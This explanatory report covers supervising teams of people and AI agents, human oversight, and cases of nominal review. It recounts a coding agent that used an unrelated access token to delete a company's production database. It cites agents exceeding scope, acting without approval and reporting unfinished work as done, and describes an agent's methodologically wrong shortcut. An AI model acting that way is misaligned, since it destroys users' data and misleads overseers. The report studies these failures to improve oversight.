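# Supervising mixed teams of people and AI agents: skills, credentials and local competence checks

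## What does a supervisor of people and AI agents do, and which skills does that take?

In a mixed team, people and AI agents share the tasks and one person is responsible for the result. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. The supervisor monitors and judges the agents' work, stops or corrects it when needed, and usually also manages the people on the team. Companies now assign people to this role, but no generally recognised qualification shows that a person can do it.

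Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. While a chatbot replies and waits, an agent breaks a goal into steps, looks things up, writes files, sends messages, and revises its plan when a step fails. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two properties that affect how much supervision an agent needs. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent that can pay money out of the company's account has a larger action-space than one that can only read a customer database. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved.

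In an invented example, a home insurer has a claims team of one supervisor, four human handlers and twelve AI agents. When a customer reports a burst pipe, an agent reads the report and photographs, checks the policy, asks for missing receipts, and settles the claim or proposes a settlement. The handlers take large and disputed claims, and any others the agents pass to them. Each agent processes twenty claims a day, so the supervisor is responsible for 240 agent decisions a day, as well as the handlers' decisions.

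### How much the person decides

IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, from approving everything to approving nothing. It draws on a scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

| Degree | What needs a person's approval | What the claims supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every step | Reads and approves each lookup, letter and payment before it happens |
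| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | Approves each payment and each change to a customer's record, and takes over a claim halfway if it goes wrong |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Sees payments above, say, £2,000 and claims on which an agent has got stuck |
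| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing while the work runs, though someone may audit it later | Reads a sample of closed claims and the team's figures |

The volume of approvals pushes teams down this table. If a claim takes ten separate actions, approving every step means 2,400 approvals a day, or one every twelve seconds for eight hours. IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. But a supervisor who moves from approving payments to only observing them can no longer prevent a wrong one, and finds out about it after the money has gone.

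One team can also work at several degrees at once, because the degree can be set for each action instead of each agent. IMDA's revised edition, published in May 2026, keeps the four degrees and describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent set up its coding agent, CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit a file, and that approval expires when the session ends. It also needs approval to run a command on the machine, but that approval then holds for that project or command. The claims supervisor could similarly let agents read policies without approval but handle the large payments herself.

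### One working day

Before any agent starts work on the claims from an overnight storm, the supervisor has to decide which damage counts as storm damage, which photographs suffice, how much an agent may pay without asking, and which cases go straight to a handler. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, take a similar list from the AI company Anthropic's report on its own multi-agent research tool: a clear objective, a specified output, an explanation of which tools to use, and boundaries. If the objective is vague, agents may return results that are irrelevant or that nobody can reconcile.

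Setting an agent's permissions is a separate job from writing its instructions. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a software platform for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test area separate from the live system. The agent hit a credential mismatch, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token that would allow the deletion. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion destroyed the company's production database and its backups, and thirty hours later Crane was still restoring service. This is a single case, reported by Crane himself, but the mechanism is general. Telling an agent to leave other customers' records alone protects them less than giving it a login that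 cannot open them. For riskier actions, IMDA's revised edition also recommends limiting access in preference to relying on instructions.

Supervisors have to watch running agents for failures, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what to look for. It draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and sorts the complaints in them into 23 types of failure. These are cases in which an agent handled the job in a way its user had not wanted: it exceeded the scope, took a consequential step without approval, reported unfinished work as done, or used up time without making progress. Plain incapacity, such as failing to solve a coding problem, is excluded. In the same study, 73 experienced users judged failure scenarios and rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Those ratings are opinions rather than counts of what people caught,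 and the posts are heavily weighted towards coding. Even so, a supervisor who sees no sign of trouble has only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

The supervisor then reviews the finished claims. They can compare the proposed sum with the policy, which takes a minute, or check how the agent reached it, which takes far longer and catches different mistakes. Building an agent takes little time, but validating its output takes much more, according to MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, a November 2026 article on the work of the management professors Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan. Validation needs experts in the field, and the article adds that organisations have to reward them for the time they spend on it.

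After lunch she discovers that three agents have been applying last year's excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays. She overrides them. An override is a supervisor's decision to reject, change or halt what the AI system has produced or is doing. To do this, she pauses the three agents, holds the payments not yet sent, replaces the outdated document, reruns the morning's claims, and checks whether any other agent has picked up the wrong figure. IMDA lists the spread of such an error as a cascading effect, in which one agent's mistake passes into the work of the agents after it.

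The supervisor cannot repair the vendor's software or decide whether the insurer must write to customers it underpaid, so she escalates those problems to the people who can. The agents also escalate cases to the handlers. Schneier and Sanders advise that customer-service agents should always pass on unusual cases and requests for special treatment, especially where the law or money is at stake, and include a short summary of the case so far.

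The supervisor spends the rest of the day on the four handlers. The agents now process the easy claims, so the handlers see mostly hard files and angry customers. One handler has stopped questioning what the agents propose, and another redoes every proposal from scratch. A new recruit has no simple claims to learn on. A manager from thirty years ago would recognise all of these as management problems, but the agents are a new cause.

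### What checking an agent involves: evidence from a laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give ordinary laboratory tasks to agents, including the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and ask whether the agents do them in a way a scientist would accept. The paper starts from the observation that a person who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to carry out the task. What the person asked for, what the agent planned and what it did can differ, and the finished output may not show this.

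One task used video of fruit flies under a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved in each condition. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across flies. The agent's figures fell within the team's tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the researchers reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true mean. Passi and Singh describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same procedure could have given a wrong number that looked just as plausible.

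Reviewing agents' work after it is finished, called post-hoc auditing, is laborious. In one study, Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, received a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain its steps is a poor shortcut, because the explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

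Real-time monitoring means checking the agent's work as it happens, while errors are still easy to fix. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, showed them a simple check for a task that labels each moment of a fly's walk as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. Ryo looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The plot can still look plausible when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without causing an error in the code. Passi and Singh conclude that a monitor needs a few well-chosen cues tied to the method, and that a scrolling log of everything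 the agent does is little help. For the claims supervisor, one cue might be today's average payment for a burst pipe beside last month's, which would probably have exposed the wrong excess before lunch.

Steering means setting limits on what the agent can access and giving it guidance before it starts work. People in the laboratory disagreed about how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would merely assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small trial, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more computation and so cost more. Supervisors face the same trade-off every day,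 because an agent with too little guidance has to guess, while spelling out every detail uses up the time that delegation was meant to save.

Across all three practices Passi and Singh find the same four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it fails.
- Observation: a sufficient view of its intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its results.
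- Control: a real ability to direct it, for instance by restricting its data or forbidding certain actions.
- Intervention: the ability to pause, redirect, roll back or shut it down in time.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly supplied intervention and sometimes control. They neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. As a result, a supervisor may have a pause button but be unable to tell when to press it. Passi and Singh also want employers to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest its output, since otherwise the supervisor may take the blame for failures she could not have prevented.

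This evidence comes from a few closely described cases, so it shows how such failures happen but not how often. The team examined its runs after they had finished, so there is less evidence on live monitoring than on auditing. The claims supervisor's position is also harder than Ryo's, because the laboratory already knew the right answers to the tasks it tested agents on and she has no answer key.

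### Oversight beyond one desk

One supervisor cannot do all of this, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to divide the work. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Under this definition, oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

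They separate three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many outputs over days or weeks and changing the system, the task or the staffing. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. The episode of the wrong excess involves all three. Correcting one customer's settlement is real-time work, replacing the document the agents read from is systemic work, and deciding what the insurer owes the customers it has already underpaid is compliance work.

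Air traffic control is one of their worked examples. AI tools predict the paths of aircraft, warn of conflicts and recommend ways round them. The controller responsible for a sector of airspace can accept a recommendation, adjust it, override it, check with the pilot, or switch the function off and return to manual procedure. The controllers' supervisors watch the load across sectors, merging sectors when traffic is too light and splitting them when it is too heavy. In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers study logs of accepted and rejected recommendations to find recurring errors. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they go into use. Compliance staff can demand evidence and suspend a system or a person. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air while a controller decides what to do, but an insurance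 claim can wait until tomorrow, so the claims supervisor can halt her agents with little disruption if her employer lets her.

The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Its developers tried it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps. In the hiring case, for example, two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Nobody has yet measured whether organisations that adopt the framework catch more errors.

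### Missing an error and rejecting good work

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of error among many cases that have none. She can miss an error or reject sound work. Her detection rate is the share of errors she catches, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

Suppose 15 of the 240 decisions the claims team's agents make each day are wrong and 225 are right. The supervisor catches 12 of the wrong ones and rejects 18 of the right ones.

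- Detection rate: 12 ÷ 15 = 80%
- False-alarm rate: 18 ÷ 225 = 8%

Of the 30 decisions she rejects, 18 were fine. She has judged 219 of the 240 correctly (12 errors caught and 207 sound decisions approved), or about 91%. A colleague who approves everything without reading it judges 225 correctly, or about 94%. When errors are rare, someone who does no supervising will often score higher in this way, so the two rates have to be kept separate and the consequences of each kind of mistake matter. A missed error might mean an unlawful refusal, while a false alarm might take up ten minutes of a handler's time.

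A colleague who approves everything the agents propose may be lazy, but he may also be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a patient whose insulin pump adjusts the dose automatically, and who may trust the device over her own symptoms. Passi and Singh point out that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Rejecting too much gets less attention, but it is also a fault, because redoing every proposal from scratch defeats the purpose of having agents.

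### The skills, old and new

These tasks take six skills, the most familiar of which is knowledge of the field. Only someone who knows how biologists average flies could see that the agent had done it wrongly, and only someone who knows insurance will recognise last year's excess. This knowledge also matters before the work starts. *Johns Hopkins Business School professors on the MBA* (Agarwal, Gao and Triantis, 2026) describes a class in which students built trading agents for a simulation. The agents treated market events as if they had no order in time, and lost 4%. After the students wrote the order into explicit rules, the agents gained 17.2%. This is a classroom anecdote with no controlled comparison, but it shows the students supplying knowledge that the agents lacked.

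Knowing how agents fail is a new skill for supervisors. A human handler who has checked a policy carefully will rarely invent a receipt two minutes later, and managers rely on that kind of consistency when they judge competence. Agents are less consistent. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a given failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. This fits the idea that knowledge of agent failures comes partly from exposure, but a survey of opinions cannot establish that.

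Clear delegation is an ordinary management skill, and one experiment tested whether people who lead humans well also lead AI agents well. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people led teams through puzzles in which each member held clues the others lacked. Each leader worked with six groups of people and also did six puzzles with AI agents as followers. Leaders' scores in the two settings correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement noise. Good leaders asked more questions in both settings. Warm, positive language was associated with success in leading people but made no clear difference with agents. The experiment gives strong evidence about drawing information out of a team and combining it. However, the agents stood in for human colleagues and had no database they could damage, and the test was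 not designed to measure whether a leader could catch a false report.

Calibrated doubt means trusting an agent about as much as its record on the particular task justifies. Managers have always had to do this with staff, but the usual cues mislead with an agent, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. The Johns Hopkins professors add that agents have no salary, career or reputation at stake, so they lack the pressures that keep people careful. Letting volunteers take the job doesn't solve this, because Weidmann and colleagues found that people who overrated their own performance were keener to lead AI agents, with a correlation of 0.29, almost the same as for leading people.

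Intervention is partly new to managers. Any manager has told someone to stop, but few have had to revoke a login, roll back a batch of changes and trace a wrong figure through several other workers' output within the hour. The supervisor also has to do this while the other agents keep working. According to MIT Sloan's summary of Kellogg and Ramakrishnan's work, managers have to learn to shift from doing one thing at a time to running many tasks in parallel.

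The sixth skill, leading people, is still the same kind of work. The supervisor has to notice when one handler has stopped checking the agents' work and another trusts none of it, and talk to both.

Management scholars and commentators disagreed during 2026 about how far the skills of managing people carry over to managing AI agents. Moore (2026), in *Deeper Dive*, finds the parallels between human teams and agent teams "surprisingly strong" and urges engineers to take a management course. Schneier and Sanders also expect long-standing management principles to work well, though much of their evidence comes from one company's account of its own product. Agarwal, Gao and Triantis agree that the work takes management skills, which as business school professors they have an interest in saying. But they call managing agents "fundamentally different" from managing people because agents lack judgement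 and fail in surprising ways. The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the job. Dividing up work, briefing and coordinating resemble ordinary management, and the experiment with 249 leaders supports that. Judging whether a finished-looking result is sound resembles it much less, and a good manager of people may have no advantage there.

### Competence, credential, authority

Having a skill, proving it and being free to use it are separate matters. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a stated standard, not just attendance at training. For the claims supervisor, the standard might be to catch at least 12 of 15 wrong settlements while rejecting no more than 18 of 225 sound ones. A credential is a qualification issued by an outside body that counts beyond one employer. Authority is the recognised power to overrule or stop the system without needing permission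 or suffering for it afterwards.

A supervisor can have a credential, demonstrated competence or the authority to intervene without having the other two. An experienced claims manager may hold a respected insurance diploma but never have shown that she can catch an agent's mistakes. Her deputy may catch nearly all of them but need a director's approval to pause a single agent, so payments continue to go out while he waits.

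## How does a supervisor end up unable to overrule the machine?

The deputy who has to wait for a director is a nominal supervisor, someone who holds the role but can't change what the machine does. Lack of power is one cause. A supervisor may also be unable to see what the system did, be unable to judge it, have no time to look, or expect to suffer for disagreeing. These five causes often occur together, but an employer has to tell them apart because they need different remedies. For example, a course on how agents fail may help a supervisor who can't judge their work, but not one who has two seconds per case.

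Most of the documented cases involve software older and simpler than AI agents, such as scoring tools and matching lists. But the employee's position is much the same, because the software proposes or acts and a person is supposed to catch its errors before they affect the patient, driver or job applicant.

### Refusing claims without seeing the file

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the health insurer Cigna had been refusing certain claims. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal, and one of Cigna's medical directors signed the refusals in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and two former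 Cigna doctors said the claims didn't even include the patient's race or gender.

A director in that position could be an excellent doctor and still have no way to spot a wrong refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary, although the test had already confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

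Cigna estimated, in a document that ProPublica saw, that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. The directors would therefore rarely have learned which of their refusals were wrong.

### How much time the doctors had

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours of medical review for all of them together. One director alone refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Those months had 41 weekdays, so even a director who took no holidays and did nothing else would have had very little time for each claim:

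- Time available: 41 days × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1,180,800 seconds
- Most time possible per claim: 1,180,800 ÷ 121,000 = 9.8 seconds
- Time needed at one minute per claim: 121,000 ÷ 60 = 2,017 hours, or about a year of full-time work

In practice it went faster. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty refusals took ten seconds.

The shortage of time was part of the design. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than paying it. Having doctors review every refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more of them. Cigna also sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Anyone who opened the files would have looked slow on it.

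Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reproduces a later statement in which the company added that the review came after treatment and so denied nobody care, that most patients paid nothing extra, and that PxDx was not "powered by AI or an algorithm".

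Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors controlled PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, as Hilton quotes the ruling. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the allegations would support a lawsuit if they were true. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty could go ahead. Drozd dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's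 Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because they had not answered Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never handled their claims.

Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Their proposed timetable allowed written argument until March 2027 over whether the two may represent a wider class, and set trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit was under way in Connecticut. The California court had not by then decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. Drozd's ruling depends on what Cigna's plans promised, so it doesn't establish a general duty to look at the file.

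### Rejecting job applicants at a glance

A supervisor can have all the information on her screen and still not use it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this in recruitment. *Recruitment rewired*, which it published in March 2026, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding is that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions in which no person has a meaningful part.

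The employers' tools typically analysed an applicant's written answers and skills tests and produced a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter had set for qualities such as adaptability. Hiring managers then looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage by hand, so most of the employers believed that the tool supported a human decision. But in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants ranked near the bottom.

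In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also open the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but looks at the greens first, reviews some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls these quick rejections rubber-stamping and treats them as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Candidates marked green in the same round may have had a genuine human decision.

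A lack of time and attention seems to be almost the only cause in this case. The manager could see the answers, and nothing suggests that the manager couldn't judge them or wasn't allowed to put a red candidate through. The training was also right, but it didn't change what the manager did. If the tool wrongly marks a strong applicant red, almost certainly no one will notice. The mistake won't come to light later either, because a rejected applicant never gets to show what she would have done in the job.

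By contrast, the ICO accepts a process in which a recruiter reads all the scores and answers, weighs them with other material such as CVs, and decides on each candidate. It does not count designing or configuring the scoring as review, since that work was finished before anyone applied. By the same reasoning, the instructions the claims supervisor gives her agents before a storm are not a review of any customer's claim.

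The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the findings, it called on businesses to review their practices.

The employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO says this was not an audit or an investigation. It does not say how many fell short. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to take part, so actual practice may be worse. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

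### Reviewers whose competence nobody could show

Uber's software checked for signs of fraud among its drivers, such as cancelling many rides in a short time. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated each alert, and that two team members had to agree before the company closed a driver's account. Under Uber's protocols, they were to consider facts beyond those the software supplied. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and found "meaningful human intervention", as the Dutch law firm De Clercq reported.

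On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers who had sued. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) sets out the court's reasoning. The court noted that Uber, in its own privacy statement, said it made automated decisions when it deactivated users for fraud, and that the company's messages to drivers were very general and mentioned no concrete conduct. It found that the human part in the dismissals was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

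According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not explained how its reviewers influenced the outcome. Nor was there any sign that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case notes that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

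The court also considered the reviewers' qualifications. Uber had never explained what training they had or how much they knew, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*. The judges counted Uber's failure to show that the Kraków team was competent against the company, though they did not find the team incompetent.

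The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him personally before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible enough. The interview meant that somebody had at least looked for information the software lacked, whereas two reviewers agreeing with the software had left no evidence that either had thought about the case.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and pointed out that the rulings concerned a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not given two drivers the explanation the appeal court had ordered. ADCU, the drivers' union, said Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties.

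This ruling concerns missing proof of competence. The fruit-fly analysis in Passi and Singh's laboratory is a better example of what a reviewer without the right knowledge would let through.

### When the system acts first

A reviewer has least power when the software acts before anyone can object. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for a practice of this kind. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, Uber had suspended drivers over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers over low customer ratings, without any human intervention. The Amsterdam court had earlier dealt with decisions in which people played only a symbolic part.

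Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber disputes the findings and said it would appeal. The company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that drivers could contest a suspension. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

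Even by Uber's description, a review that begins after an account is suspended can reopen the account but can't prevent the loss of income in between. The claims supervisor has the same problem when she only observes payments. Her deputy could act in time, but his employer has given the decision to someone else.

### Penalties for disagreeing

Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023), reporting for the medical news site STAT, described how an employer can let staff disagree with an algorithm but punish them when they do. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Its case managers dealt with the patients and nursing homes, so they could see when someone needed longer. Internal documents and former employees showed that their managers had set a target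 of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, which is less than five hours on a projected stay of 20 days. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions and was only a guide to the care a patient might need. Patients' families sued in November 2023, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed their contract claims to proceed. Neither that ruling nor the one against Cigna decided whether the allegations were true.

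### Why agreeing is usually safer

A supervisor may find it safer to agree with the machine, even though most employers have no rule against overriding it. If she approves a wrong settlement, she can say that the system recommended it, and she shares the blame with the vendor, the people who set up the agents, and everyone else who trusted them. But she alone is blamed for rejecting a sound one. The override has her name on it, a handler has lost ten minutes, and the agent's original proposal shows that she was wrong.

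A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how far this can push her. Suppose a wrong settlement costs the insurer £200 and an unnecessary rejection costs £5 of a handler's time. The insurer gains from an override whenever the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs:

- For the insurer: 5 ÷ (5 + 200) = 2.4%
- For the supervisor, if a mistaken override damages her four times as much as a mistaken approval: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

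If the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is wrong, the insurer would want her to stop the payment, but she protects herself by letting it through. Being better at spotting errors doesn't resolve this conflict between her interests and the insurer's. Her employer can reduce it by recording approvals as carefully as overrides and by not holding reasonable false alarms against her.

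An experiment on medical liability gives some support to the idea that people are blamed differently for following a machine and for overruling it. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more leniently for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency to a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical cases, so this doesn't show how managers treat employees. But a doctor who read the results would have a reason to follow the system's advice, at least when it recommends standard care.

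### The moral crumple zone

Following the machine stops being an excuse when the harm is serious and public. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person blamed similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

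A later case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for another second, because Uber had built in that delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while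 its software was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last few seconds. The Board found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the programme and checking work messages. The Board also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine drives well for hours. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

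In March 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Tempe fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake, and she might have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. So she had more control than the phrase "barely controlled" suggests, and the investigators had reason to fault her. But Uber had chosen the braking delay, the disabled safety system and the single operator, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

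On most days, an ordinary supervisor is safer agreeing with the system, but if it causes a disaster, people will ask why she agreed. Elish's argument is partly about design, because a company that keeps a person nearby without giving her a fair chance to intervene also gives itself someone to blame.

### Can a human overseer make a bad system easier to adopt?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and finds that they typically let governments use an algorithm in consequential decisions if a person oversees it, keeps discretion over the outcome, or plays a meaningful part. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, citing experiments in which people missed the algorithm's errors or corrected it in the wrong places. If he is right, requiring oversight reassures officials and the public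 but leaves most of the danger in place. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

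The Uber litigation gives evidence both for and against his worry. In 2021 a court accepted the company's description of a two-person review, and that description alone defeated the drivers' claim. The appeal court asked for evidence that the review had made a difference, and the drivers won because the law required real human involvement. A legal requirement for human involvement can therefore expose a faulty process as well as excuse it, if someone checks the process and has the power to demand evidence. But the drivers had to go through two courts to win, and most people who lose an account or a small insurance claim will not sue.

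Other legal scholars accept much of Green's evidence but would keep human oversight. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person may have in an automated process. Others include slowing a decision down, justifying it, and treating the person affected with dignity. A reviewer who catches few errors could still be worth having if a refused claimant can explain her case to someone who listens. Crootof and her colleagues also criticise laws that add a person without specifying her role, since comforting claimants takes different skills and powers from catching mistakes. This defence of oversight is weaker for the claims supervisor, because she never meets most of the customers and her employer expects her to catch errors.

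Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) starts from the same concern that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, with limited terms, collective decisions, transparency and a duty to give reasons. This is similar to Green's institutional approach, but Laux focuses on checking the overseers, whereas Green would first ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

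Much of the disagreement is about how often well-placed supervisors catch errors, and about who has to prove it and when. Green's rule applies to governments, but if it were extended to the home insurer, the insurer would need evidence, before its agents settled their first claim, that the supervisor can catch their mistakes. Uber had to produce evidence about its reviewers only after it had closed the drivers' accounts and the drivers had sued.

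## Does training or experience make people better at catching AI errors?

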